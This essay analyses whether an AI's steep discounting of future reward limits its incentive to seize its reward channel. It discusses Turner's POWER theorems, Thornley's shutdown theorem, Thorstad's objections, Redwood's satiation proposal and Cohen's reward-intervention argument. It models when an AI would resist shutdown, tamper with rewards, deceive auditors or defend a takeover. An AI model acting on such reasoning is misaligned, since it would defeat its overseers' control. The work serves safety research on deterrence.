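The columns agree for a patient agent and differ greatly for an impatient one. If working toward control yields as much immediate reward as the alternatives, steep discounting only makes the agent indifferent, because it is comparing one random reward with another. But if that work yields less immediate reward, steep discounting almost eliminates the incentive. The reply from impatience therefore depends as much on its third premise, that gaining control means giving up reward now, as on a low γ.

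In some environments, γ also has no effect on which action is best. Theorem 5.3 of the 2020 version identifies these environments for the case where actions have deterministic outcomes. For γ to affect the best action under some reward function, the agent must face a possible trade-off between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. Specifically, it must have two possible next states, A and B, such that B leads in one step to a third state that A does not lead to in one step. It must also be true either that the agent can't reach the third state directly from its current state, or that it can neither stay in A nor move from A to B.

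If every state were one step from every other, there would be no such trade-off. The agent would go to the best state and stay there, whatever its γ. An AI whose quickest way to take its reward channel also kept it for good would be in a similar position. (Turner and colleagues also prove that a change of reward function can make the same policies optimal at a different γ, so optimal behaviour alone doesn't reveal how patient an agent is.)

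### Impatient agents and short-term power

A low γ changes which states have the most POWER, but an agent with a very short horizon can still have a great deal of it. Turner and colleagues suggest that greedier optimal policies might tend to accumulate short-term POWER, and patient ones long-term POWER. At γ = 0, only the next step counts, so if actions have deterministic outcomes, the states with the most POWER are those with the most possible next states, even if all of those lead to a dead end.

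A state with nine neighbours that all lead to the same inescapable state can have more POWER than a state with only two neighbours, even if the agent can stay in either of those two. With uniform rewards, the first state has a POWER of 0.9 − 0.4γ and the second 2/3, so the first has more whenever γ is below about 0.58. An impatient agent might similarly value an hour's access to many computer systems over permanent access to a few. Such brief, broad power would not necessarily be safer for the people affected.

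Patience also affects how much an agent cares about reversible changes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two states are each one certain step from the other, their POWER differs by less than (1−γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 this is about 0.01. A patient agent loses almost nothing by having to undo such a move, so it cares mostly about changes it can't reverse. At γ = 0.5 the bound is 1, which is too loose to be informative. An impatient agent could therefore care a lot about which state it occupies, even if it could easily move back later.

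An action can also give more POWER but be less likely to be optimal. The 2020 version includes an environment in which moving right leads to a later choice and moving up does not, so moving right always gives more POWER. But at γ = 0.12, when high rewards are more common than low ones (the chance that a state's reward is below x is x²), an optimal policy is more likely to go up.

This can happen in a small environment of the same sort, where one action leads to a state in which the agent stays forever and the other leads through two states to a choice between two places to stay. With the same reward distribution and γ = 0.12, the action without a choice is optimal for about 51 per cent of reward functions. The eventual choice affects only about 1.4 per cent of the total discount weight. The path to it averages the rewards of several states, and with this distribution such an average is slightly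 less likely than not to exceed a single state's reward. With uniform rewards, the action leading to the choice is optimal slightly more often than the other.

The margin is tiny, but the example shows that seeking POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues prove that the layout of an environment isn't enough to determine whether it is, since the answer may depend on the distribution of rewards. At low γ, the theorems therefore don't predict whether agents will seek or avoid POWER, except where exact copies exist.

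### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is broader than discounting. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that power helps with many goals, that many agents pursue it, and that they pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Arguments for an AI catastrophe require the third claim, and he thinks the theorems fall well short of establishing it.

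Thorstad calls one of the problems premise shifting. A result that agents tend to avoid shutdown would help explain why we couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that the AI would try. Turner and colleagues offer their conjecture about accumulating resources to fill this gap. Thorstad replies that keeping options open may not require disempowering anyone. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even remove options, since it could leave an AI with fewer agents to interact with.

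I think Thorstad is right about this gap, and a defender of the reply from impatience has even less reason than he does to accept the conjecture, because the conjecture covers only γ near 1. Turner and colleagues also warn that trained policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But the comparison with robbing a bank is less reassuring for a reward-motivated AI. Thorstad's other values stop him from robbing one. An AI that values only reward has no other values, so it would hold back only if the power came too late or getting it meant giving up too much reward.

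Thorstad also asks what happens if designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the agent would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states isn't a good way to predict its behaviour.

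The second half of the dilemma is more serious. The results depend on how we divide the world into states and on the assumption that any state's reward can be swapped with any other's. Someone who wants a vaccine doesn't assign a separate, independent value to each of a thousand ways of counting sheep. In the 2020 version, Turner and colleagues concede that they could prove little of interest without neutral assumptions about reward, since a suitably chosen distribution could favour any action. They then appeal to realistic goals, such as cleaning a room, making a vaccine or making coffee, none of which an agent can achieve once it has been switched off.

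This is a better answer to Dreamland than the count because it relies on what the goals have in common. It also makes the horizon matter again. An agent that wants to make one cup of coffee needs to stay on until the coffee is ready but gains nothing from staying on for the next decade. If it wants a reward for every cup from now on, how long it wants to stay on depends on its γ.

Thorstad's other main objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards tells us little about the agent. He imagines one in the two-room environment that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, so it would shut itself down. If we swapped that 3 with the 1 it assigns to a state in the right-hand room, it would go right instead. But the agent acts on the values it has, whatever other values are possible. Someone who wants to help an old woman across the street isn't likely to rob her just because most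 rearrangements of their values would favour a crime.

His example also depends on patience, although he doesn't give a discount factor. After the swap, shutdown gives a reward of 1 at every step, while the right-hand room gives 0 at the entrance and 3 at every step after that. The room is better than shutdown only if 3γ is greater than 1, so an agent with γ below 1/3 would still shut itself down.

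Thorstad also considers reading the count as a description of the agents that designers might easily have produced by accident. If training could just as easily have given an AI any rearrangement of its values, the proportion of rearrangements that favour avoiding shutdown would matter a great deal. He objects that this assumes designers have very little influence over what they build. He adds that the theorems model agents without much moral understanding or motivation, and that reinforcement learning may be too simple a model of a mind clever enough to take over the world.

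Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a partial answer. It extends the theorems from optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures whose targets depend on a parameter, and Turner notes that useful training processes often fit this description. As the power at stake increases, a larger proportion of parameter settings leads to power seeking. Turner and his co-author Prasad Tadepalli have speculated that different reward settings would give a trained AI different internal goals, most of which would favour power. Thorstad correctly replies that this goes far beyond what they have proved. Even if the speculation were correct, developers don't choose reward settings at random, so the settings they choose might not produce goals that favour power.

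Thorstad and Turner also disagree about what an AI's understanding of human wishes implies about its behaviour. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give people tumours to find a cancer cure faster, it said it would not and explained why. Turner would answer that an AI may know what people want and still not do it, because its actions depend on its objective. GPT-4o's reply shows that it had the relevant knowledge, which was not in dispute, but is weaker evidence about what it would do with a real opportunity and a strong incentive.

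### One reward-motivated AI

Much of this dispute is about what goals an AI is likely to end up with. The reply from impatience starts from an AI whose goal we have already specified, so the proportion of possible goals that favour power has little bearing on that reply. The AI's reward function may or may not be among the majority that favour power.

For this AI, the states are not interchangeable. Once it controls its reward channel and can give itself the maximum reward, further options are useful to it only for protecting that control. Suppose it can choose between a state that leads to ten others where it can stay and a state that leads to only one, where it controls the channel. The first has more POWER (10/11 against 1/2 if rewards are uniformly distributed). But if none of the ten gives the maximum reward and the AI can reach all eleven equally soon, it would choose the state with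 less POWER at any γ above 0.

The theorems also treat shutdown as interchangeable with other states. It can have any reward, including the highest, which is why 1/11 of the reward functions in the grid favour it. But an AI that receives no reward after shutdown, and values only positive reward, would avoid shutdown at every γ above 0 if doing so required no sacrifice. The value of γ determines how much it would give up to avoid a shutdown that is some way off. Counting reward functions doesn't measure this, because it is a trade-off made by one agent. A theorem on patience by the philosopher Elliott Thornley addresses such trade-offs.

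POWER does matter directly to an agent that doesn't yet know what will earn it reward. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that periodically receives a new task from a known distribution, with enough time between tasks to reach any state. Its best plan during each break is to go to the state from which it would do best on average across the possible tasks. An AI that expected its developers to keep changing what they reward would be in a similar situation, so it would have a reason to seek general-purpose power. If it discounted steeply, it would prepare only for tasks that were about to begin. If it could set its own reward, it would not need to prepare for any of them.

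POWER also assumes that the agent can find its best policy, which may be far from true of a real AI. The 2020 version points out that, in this sense, a person buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, because one of the available choices is the winning number. The paper describes an agent with an astronomical number of actions, only two of which lead to two particularly useful states. If the agent explores at random, it will almost certainly never find those states, even though they count fully towards its POWER. A reward-motivated AI might likewise have a quick route to lasting control that it doesn't know about. Its discount rate would then matter less than its lack of knowledge, at least until it learned more.

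## What an impatient agent will pay to control its reward

In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) asks how to design a useful agent that shuts down when people press a button and doesn't try to influence whether they press it. His theorem on patience is about how much an agent would give up to influence whether people shut it down. An agent that interferes with the button loses time it could spend on its goals. Thornley argues that we can't rely on this loss to deter it, because an agent patient enough to be useful will often accept the loss.

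For a reward-motivated AI, which receives no reward once it is off, staying on is part of controlling its reward channel.

### Thornley's theorem on patience

Thornley gives each step a utility, a number that measures how far the agent achieves its goals at that step. For a reward-motivated AI, this would be its reward. A possible future is a list of utilities, which ends in "shutdown" if somebody presses the button. For instance, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means a utility of 6 at the first step, 2 at the second, and shutdown at the third.

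The theorem makes four assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- It is indifferent between two futures that have the same utility at every step and shutdown at the same step.
- Given any two options, it either prefers one or values them exactly equally.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.

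The agent must also be patient. It is patient about a future with some utility at an early step and some at a later one if it would accept e less at the early step for x more at the later one, and would turn down e more at the early step if that meant y less at the later one. An agent that never made such trades would always maximize utility at the next step. Thornley expects such an agent to be of little use, since a step may last no longer than a single action.

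Now suppose somebody would press the button at the later step, so that the agent would lose that step and everything after it. According to the theorem, the agent would give up e at the early step to stay on and get x more than originally planned at the later one, or it would give up e to shut down if staying on meant getting y less at the later step, or both.

The proof compares the original future with the one that ends in shutdown. If the agent prefers the original, it likes the version with e less early and x more later even better, so it also prefers that version to shutdown. If it prefers shutdown to the original, it also prefers shutdown to the version with e more early and y less later, because it likes that version less than the original. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. A reward-motivated AI that expects positive reward would therefore give up some early reward to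 stay on, while one that expects mostly penalties might give up some to shut down.

Thornley describes an agent whose utility is the number of facts it discovers. He argues that to meet even a low standard of usefulness, the agent must prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. Suppose it could either discover 50 facts at the first step and shut down at the second, or spend the first step disabling its shutdown button and then discover 101. If it is indifferent between shutting down immediately and shutting down after one step in which it discovers nothing, it will disable the button.

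The theorem doesn't assume exponential discounting, but if we add that assumption, the agent in the example disables the button when 101γ is greater than 50. This requires little patience, since any γ above about 0.495 is enough. With γ = 0.99, the agent would give up as many as 99 facts. The amount it would give up also depends on the delay. For a gain of 10 that arrives ten steps later, an agent with γ = 0.9 would give up at most about 3.5 now, and one with γ = 0.99 about 9.

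These are preferences between futures, and the theorem doesn't show that any available action would secure the better future for that sacrifice. Thornley recognises this. He thinks training impatient agents is a promising approach, although it would make them less useful. In his view, the key question is whether people can ensure that interfering requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

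### Thorstad's reply

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such results give much reason to think that an AI about to cause a catastrophe would resist shutdown. He criticises another of Thornley's theorems, in which an agent gives up nothing by influencing the button and, if it prefers to stay on, reliably tries to prevent anyone from pressing it. Much of his criticism also applies to the theorem on patience.

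Thorstad distinguishes between what an agent prefers and what it prefers once somebody has asked it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A request to shut down could change an AI's choice in two ways. The request is evidence that carrying on might lead to disaster, which many agents would want to avoid. An AI that cares about people's wishes may also object to ignoring a request, even if it doesn't object to tampering with a button when nobody has asked it for anything.

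The second point conflicts with one of the assumptions in the theorem on patience. An agent that minds disobeying may not be indifferent between two futures with the same utilities and the same time of shutdown if it disobeys in only one of them. We could count the disobedience as a loss of utility, but then the agent might lose a lot of utility by interfering.

Thorstad concludes that anyone who uses the theorems to argue for catastrophic risk must also argue that AIs will be badly confused about human wishes, or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically. This is a fair demand. Thornley argues that it would be hard to make an AI that always does what we want, but an AI that sometimes doesn't could still stop when people warn it of a catastrophe.

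However, like his objections to the theorems on POWER, it bears more on whether we are likely to build a purely reward-motivated AI than on what such an AI would give up to stay on. A warning of catastrophe would give that AI a reason to stop only if the catastrophe would reduce its reward within its horizon.

### How long a takeover can take

Thornley's theorem doesn't account for how likely an attempt is to succeed. A simple model, constructed here as an illustration, includes both that likelihood and the delay. An AI can either obey and receive a reward of r at every step forever, or spend k steps without reward trying to seize its reward channel. With probability p it succeeds and receives R at every step from then on. If it fails, it never receives any reward again.

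Obeying is worth r/(1−γ), and trying to seize the channel is worth pγᵏR/(1−γ). Both contain the factor 1/(1−γ), which cancels, so seizing the channel is better if and only if

pγᵏR > r

If pR is greater than r, the longest delay the AI would accept is therefore the largest whole number below ln(pR/r)/ln(1/γ). The table gives this delay for R = 1 and p = 0.9.

| γ | Longest worthwhile delay if obeying pays 0.8 | Longest worthwhile delay if obeying pays 0.1 |
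|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 step | 20 steps |
| 0.99 | 11 steps | 218 steps |
| 0.999 | 117 steps | 2,196 steps |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the longest delay the AI would accept by about ten. Cutting the reward for obedience from 0.8 to 0.1 multiplies it by almost nineteen, whatever the value of γ. The reward for obedience therefore matters at least as much here as the AI's patience. If that reward were 0.9 or more, no delay would be worthwhile at any γ, and if it were zero, an AI with any γ above 0 would accept any delay.

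Steep discounting makes both distant control and distant rewards for obedience almost worthless. When the two would last equally long, discounting affects the choice only through the steps that the AI spends without reward before control starts to bring reward. In the earlier example, an AI with γ = 0.99 chose a single immediate reward of 0.01 over a takeover that needed 1,000 steps of preparation. If that takeover had a 90 per cent chance of success, the same AI would still choose it over a lifetime of obedience that brought a reward of less than about 0.00004 per step.

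Developers could also try to make a takeover slower or less likely to succeed. Adding ten steps to the delay reduces the value of trying by 65 per cent for an AI with γ = 0.9, by 10 per cent with γ = 0.99 and by 1 per cent with γ = 0.999. Halving the chance of success halves the value for all three. Delays such as a waiting period before anyone can change the grading code would therefore do most to deter the AIs that discount most steeply.

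For an episode-bounded agent with T steps left, obeying is worth rT and trying to seize the channel is worth p(T−k)R. Trying is better if

k < T(1 − r/(pR))

With R = 1, p = 0.9 and 1,000 steps left, the agent accepts a delay of up to 111 steps if obeying yields a reward of 0.8, and up to 888 if it yields 0.1. However small the reward for obeying, this agent never accepts a delay as long as the episode. An exponential discounter has no such maximum delay. With γ = 0.99 its effective horizon is 100 steps, but the table shows that it would work for 218 steps without reward if obeying yielded little enough.

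The formula assumes that the agent receives reward throughout the episode. If reward comes only at the end, as is usual for language models, the AI loses no reward while it prepares. It would try to seize the channel whenever pR is greater than r, as long as it could finish in time. An AI with a 90 per cent chance of raising its final score from 0.8 to 1 would try even if this took almost the whole episode. Discounting within the episode wouldn't change this, because both possible rewards arrive at the same moment.

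### Paying for obedience

If the reward for obedience matters this much, developers could increase it to make an AI less tempted to take control of its reward. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes this for AIs that want something developers can easily provide, such as a high score. In its main example, developers give an AI called Alex a reward of 1 after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. Alex wants developers to compute a training update from this reward but doesn't care whether they deploy the updated model, so they give up very little by providing the reward.

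Developers could work out how much to pay an AI by offering it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of the cheap outcome it most wants and a 1 per cent chance of a neutral outcome. They would adjust the payment until the AI is indifferent between the two. If all its unintended wants are for cheap outcomes, an AI offered that payment should try to take over only if its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying.

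This is the condition in the model with no delay. If the AI is 90 per cent confident that the developers will keep rewarding it, the threshold is 0.891, so a takeover with a 90 per cent chance of success would be slightly better than obeying. A single step of delay would remove this advantage for an AI with γ = 0.9 or 0.99. An AI with γ = 0.999 would accept up to ten steps of delay.

An impatient AI also needs less assurance about the distant future. In the earlier example, an AI receives 0.8 per step for obeying. If its operators will shut it down in 100 steps unless it seizes the channel first, the longest worthwhile delay with γ = 0.9 is still one step, because the rewards it would lose after shutdown already had almost no weight. With γ = 0.99, the longest worthwhile delay rises from 11 steps to 57. With γ = 0.999, the AI would seize the channel even if it could only just finish before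 the shutdown. Plans to replace an AI could therefore give a moderately patient one a strong reason to act, but would hardly affect a very impatient one.

Redwood Research lists three ways paying an AI could fail: the AI may be very confident that it can take over, it may not believe that the payments will continue, or it may also want things that are expensive to provide. In the last case, payment could make matters worse. Suppose 90 per cent of an AI's motivation comes from wants that are cheap to satisfy and 10 per cent from a wish for long-term power. Once the cheap wants are satisfied, the AI would act mainly on its wish for power, although it would still fear losing its payments if the developers caught it. The developers would also have to learn what the AI wants. When Redwood Research tried the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, the model generally denied having preferences of its own,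 and it is unclear how far to believe this.

### What the model leaves out

In a 2025 essay on what would make it rational for an AI to go rogue, Carlsmith gives a fuller list of conditions. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and it must know enough about the world to notice its opportunities. It must care about the results of its actions over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, might benefit from hacking into extra computers but lack the time. The AI must also prefer its best rogue option to its best alternative.

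Carlsmith's example of the last condition is an employee deciding whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. In the model's terms, her salary is r, the money she could take is R, and her chance of getting away with it is p. But her decision would also depend on how she feels about stealing, what happens if the company catches her, and whether she can keep drawing her salary while she prepares. The model leaves out her feelings and uses simple assumptions for the other two.

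An AI that values only reward would not object to how it gained control. One with mixed motives might, and its objections are more likely to stop it if it is impatient. Suppose that a takeover needs five steps, succeeds with probability 0.9 and then yields a reward of 1 per step, while obeying yields 0.1 per step. The present value of trying, minus that of obeying, is about 4.3 with γ = 0.9, 76 with γ = 0.99 and 796 with γ = 0.999. If the AI disliked the first dishonest act as much as losing an immediate reward of 5, this would stop it only with γ = 0.9. The factor 1/(1−γ) doesn't cancel here because the objection counts once, at the start, while control yields reward forever. Thornley similarly worries that a patient agent trained to dislike interfering with the shutdown button might have enough to gain to do it anyway.

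The next table shows how other changes affect the longest worthwhile delay when p = 0.9, R = 1 and obeying pays 0.8.

| Change to the model | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 11 | 117 |
| Failure brings a reward of −1 per step forever | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| The same penalty starts 50 steps after failure | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Preparation costs only 0.01 of reward per step | 22 | 238 | 2,396 |
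| Preparation costs no reward | Any delay | Any delay | Any delay |

An immediate penalty deters all three AIs. If it comes 50 steps late, it still greatly reduces the delay that the most patient AI will accept, but has no visible effect on the least patient one. For impatient AIs, developers would therefore need to detect failed attempts quickly as well as punish them. (The penalty needs to be large relative to the pay for obedience. If obeying paid only 0.1, even the immediate penalty would reduce the longest delays only to 19, 206 and 2,078 steps.)

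The last two rows are a bigger problem for the argument that impatience limits power seeking. If an AI can keep earning its ordinary reward while it prepares, the condition for trying becomes pR > r, which doesn't depend on γ or k. Even an AI with γ = 0.9 would then carry out a plan that takes thousands of steps, although it would gain almost nothing from it in present value. Bengio and colleagues expect a scheming AI to earn ordinary reward as cover while it prepares. But preparation would probably reduce that reward at least slightly, because it uses computation and attention that the AI could use for its tasks. A loss of 0.01 per step is enough to restore a limit of 22 steps at γ = 0.9.

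An AI may also have several routes to control, or be able to take only part of its reward channel. Suppose that obeying pays 0.1 and the AI has two options. A crude attack takes five steps and has a 30 per cent chance of giving it full control. A careful one takes 200 steps and has a 95 per cent chance. Multiplying each chance of success by γᵏ, we get:

| γ | Crude attack | Careful attack | Choice |
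|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | less than 0.000000001 | Crude |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.13 | Crude |
| 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.78 | Careful |

All three AIs would try to seize the channel, but the two less patient ones would choose the crude attack, which will probably fail. That attack would be worth just as much to them if it were certain to succeed but gave them a reward of only 0.3 per step, perhaps because it reached just a few of the graders. An impatient AI might therefore settle for a quick, partial takeover. If the crude attack were blocked, the AI with γ = 0.9 would obey, but the one with γ = 0.99 would switch to the careful attack.

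Carlsmith observes that classic arguments for AI takeover often assume a superintelligent AI that could take over very easily in many different ways. Such an AI could ignore the risk of failure and would probably find a route that didn't conflict with its inhibitions. He finds it worryingly plausible that a single AI could gain this kind of advantage, especially if AI capabilities advance very fast, but he thinks we may well be able to prevent it. In the model, the AI would have a p close to 1 and a k close to 0, so it would take over whenever R was greater than r, even if a low γ made it impatient. Only an AI that already received the maximum reward for obeying would have nothing to gain.

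## How long the reward channel must stay protected

An AI that seizes its reward channel may have to keep defending it, because people can take it back. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in how it receives reward. Bengio and colleagues base their account of takeover on this argument, and Cohen and Hutter add that such an agent would defend its reward indefinitely. Some steps of the argument apply to agents with any horizon, but an agent would mostly need to be patient to keep up the defence indefinitely. How long the channel needs protection also depends on when a reward becomes final. A number that a computer reads only once needs protection for a few seconds at most.

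### From a magic box to a fortress

Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in an article on The Decoder. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a computer passes the number in the picture to an agent as its reward. The number on the box is always correct, so nobody has to work out how to measure what people want.

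The agent still has to learn where its reward comes from. The reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and both hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received. To find out which is right, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Its reward is then the number on the paper, which rules out the box hypothesis, so from then on it tries to maximise the number the camera sees. The experiment always gives this result because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

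In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends six assumptions behind this argument. In simpler words:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a person at coming up with hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It probably doesn't start with a strong bias towards the box hypothesis and against the camera hypothesis.
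4. It can tell the two apart with a cheap experiment.
5. If we can't find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to target the camera. The last two imply that it can probably defend the camera against people who want to stop it.

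The assumption about bias can fail for an agent that needs to understand computers and cameras for its work, because it can represent the camera hypothesis with little extra effort. For an agent that has only ever played chess, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell. Developers could try to rule out the camera hypothesis by covering the camera themselves and pressing a button to mark the resulting reward as invalid. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen replies that the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He wants researchers to investigate whether enough such complications could make an agent disregard the camera hypothesis.

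Once the agent has settled on the camera, it wants the camera to record a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage the camera, and Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent can always use more energy to make this less likely. They conclude that the agent would compete with us for all the usable energy on Earth and leave us too little to survive.

One of the podcast's hosts asked whether fear of interference is the main reason the agent would seek power, whatever it thinks its reward is. Cohen accepts that an agent convinced of the box hypothesis might also seek power to keep the number on the box high. But that number would stay high only if the world really was good. The camera hypothesis removes this constraint. The length of the agent's horizon determines how much it cares about future interference.

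### Where the argument needs a long horizon

Cohen agrees that the behaviour he predicts depends on "fairly long time horizons". In his essay, he says that myopia casts serious doubt on the assumption that an agent can experiment without giving up much reward, because an experiment takes up a larger share of a short horizon. In the interview, he gives the extreme example of an agent that has no reason to test its two hypotheses because it cares only about its next five rewards and considers one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other.

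We can illustrate this with an agent that receives 0.8 per step for obeying. Suppose the experiment costs it one step's reward, and that if the camera hypothesis is right, it can then get the maximum reward of 1 at every later step. If q is the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis, the experiment is worthwhile when

0.2q × γ/(1−γ) > 0.8

q has to be above 44 per cent when γ = 0.9, 4 per cent when γ = 0.99 and 0.4 per cent when γ = 0.999. However, if the agent finds an experiment that gives up only 0.01 of reward, a q of 0.6 per cent is enough even at γ = 0.9. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find experiments that sacrifice little reward in most settings. A very capable agent might not need an experiment at all. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI that never tampered during training could later work out from its knowledge of computing that tampering would succeed. I therefore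 don't think impatience is a reliable obstacle at this stage, particularly for a reward-motivated AI, which is already motivated to get reward and only has to learn how it arrives.

Patience matters more once the agent knows what to target. The podcast's other host suggested that an agent could hack its own computer, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that an agent that set the relevant memory cell to the maximum and did nothing else would expect people to shut it down the next day.

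The next day may lie far beyond an agent's horizon. At one step a second, a day is 86,400 steps, and an agent with γ = 0.999 gives all rewards after that only about 3 × 10⁻³⁸ of the total weight. It would have no appreciable reason to avoid a shutdown tomorrow. At one step an hour, rewards more than a day away get 8 per cent of the weight for γ = 0.9, 79 per cent for γ = 0.99 and 98 per cent for γ = 0.999.

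The step from guarding the reward channel to guarding it without limit requires the most patience from the agent. In Cohen's example, an agent that can raise its chance of receiving the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ would take the actions that do so. Suppose an agent already receives 1 per step and can reduce its chance of permanently losing the channel from one in a million per step to one in ten million. The present value of this reduction is about 0.00008 for an agent with γ = 0.9, about 0.009 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.9 with γ = 0.999. The most patient of these agents would give up most of one step's reward for the improvement, roughly 11,000 times as much as the least patient would.

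However, the agent might not have to give up any reward to make the improvement. When the host objected that a defence against comets would take a lot of resources, Cohen replied that people feel it is bad to use up energy, but that it is unclear how to build this feeling into an agent. An AI that gets the maximum reward at every step, whatever else it does, loses no reward by working on its defences, so even with γ = 0.9 it would do so for a gain of 0.00008.

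Steep discounting would still affect which defences the agent worked on. A comet shield that takes ten years to finish is 315 million steps away at one step a second, and with γ = 0.9 its weight has about fourteen million zeros after the decimal point. No real system is likely to act on such a small number, and an episode-bounded agent would give the shield no weight if its episode ended first. Better locks on the server room could be worth having immediately. Cohen also says that once a patient agent is almost certain of maximum reward forever, it has a reason to avoid drastic actions that nobody has tried before, such as taking its own computer apart, because they might go wrong.

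So Cohen and the defenders of the reply from impatience disagree less than they seem to about how an impatient agent would behave. He writes that a chatbot which is myopic and receives its reward immediately "may not be particularly dangerous". They differ over which agents people will build. Cohen considers a future in which at least ten groups run very advanced agents without trying to avoid his assumptions. One of these assumptions is that the agent gives up little by experimenting. He gives a 30 per cent chance that it fails for at least 30 per cent of those agents, and only a 3 per cent chance that it fails for at least 90 per cent. He describes these figures as deliberately optimistic. But he has already specified that the agents plan over the long term, because he expects many organisations to want such agents, so the figures don't measure how dangerous an impatient agent would be.

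### A reward that a computer reads once

Suppose the training procedure reads the stored reward once, within a few seconds, to adjust the model. An AI that wants this number to be high then needs to control it only for those few seconds.

How long an AI must protect its reward depends on which number it cares about. Redwood Research considers an AI that wants the reward used in its training update to be high. If it found a bug that let it overwrite this value, it would do so even if its work failed the tests and the logs recorded a low score. Developers might read the logs an hour later and reverse the update, but the AI would still have gotten what it wanted, because the update had already used the high number. An AI that wanted the permanent record to show a high score would have to guard against corrections for much longer.

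Brief access can also have lasting effects. Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the output of the program that calculates reward and tampering with the program itself. Overwriting one output changes only one reward, while replacing the program with one that always returns the maximum changes every reward until somebody restores the original. An AI with a few seconds of access might replace the program because that is just as quick, but if it cares only about the current reward, it has no reason to defend the new program afterwards.

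### A reward that depends on a later audit

Developers could instead wait to settle the reward until auditors have checked the work, or until its real-world results are known. An AI that has falsified its results must then avoid detection until the audit ends. It could control the evidence throughout, or influence the auditors near the end. Brief access would be enough only if the AI could forge evidence that would pass the audit without further intervention, or change the audit's software in advance without anyone noticing.

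By then, the AI may no longer be running, but it could have left something behind to defend the reward. Cohen makes this point about off-switches, arguing that an agent might create a helper that keeps securing a computer's reward channel after people switch the computer off.

Suppose that at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody discovers and corrects the deception. If the audit is 100 steps away, an undefended deception has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving until then, so perfect protection makes it 2.7 times as valuable. If the audit is 1,000 steps away, perfect protection makes it about 23,000 times as valuable. These ratios are the same at every γ above 0, because the reward arrives at the same time, and is therefore discounted equally, whether or not the AI protects the deception.

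Impatience is less useful here than we might expect, because honest work and deception are rewarded at the same time, as they are when reward comes at the end of an episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in 100 steps is worth only 0.00003 now, so the AI would abandon honest work as readily as deception for almost any immediate reward. An episode-bounded agent would give the audit full weight if it counted the audit's result as part of the current episode's reward.

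The closing date therefore involves a trade-off. If developers reserve the right to change a reward at any time, an AI that cares about the reward's final value has a reason to control the record forever. A fixed closing date limits how long the AI needs that control, but if the date is early, even a crude deception can last long enough to succeed. Developers might do best to set a date late enough for careful checks and never revise the reward after it. They could still use anything they learned later to decide whether to keep using the AI.

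### A reward that never stops

Cohen's argument is about a stream of reward that continues indefinitely. A patient agent needs to control such a stream for as long as possible, but an impatient one gets almost all the value early. If the reward is the same at every step, the share of the stream's value beyond step T is γᵀ. The next table illustrates when this share falls to 1 per cent.

| γ | Steps | At one step a second | At one step an hour | At one step a day |
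|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 44 seconds | 1.8 days | 6 weeks |
| 0.99 | 459 | 8 minutes | 19 days | 15 months |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 77 minutes | 6 months | 12.6 years |

Brief access to the reward channel would almost completely satisfy the agent in the top left of the table. The agent in the bottom right would need to hold the channel for more than a decade, which probably means dealing with every person and organisation that might want it back.

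These periods move forward with the agent, so even an agent that cares mostly about the next 44 seconds might never be willing to hand the channel back. People would find it easier to arrange the channel's return beforehand. At the start, the agent would agree to a timer that returned the channel to them a few minutes later in exchange for almost any immediate reward, as long as it couldn't tamper with the timer.

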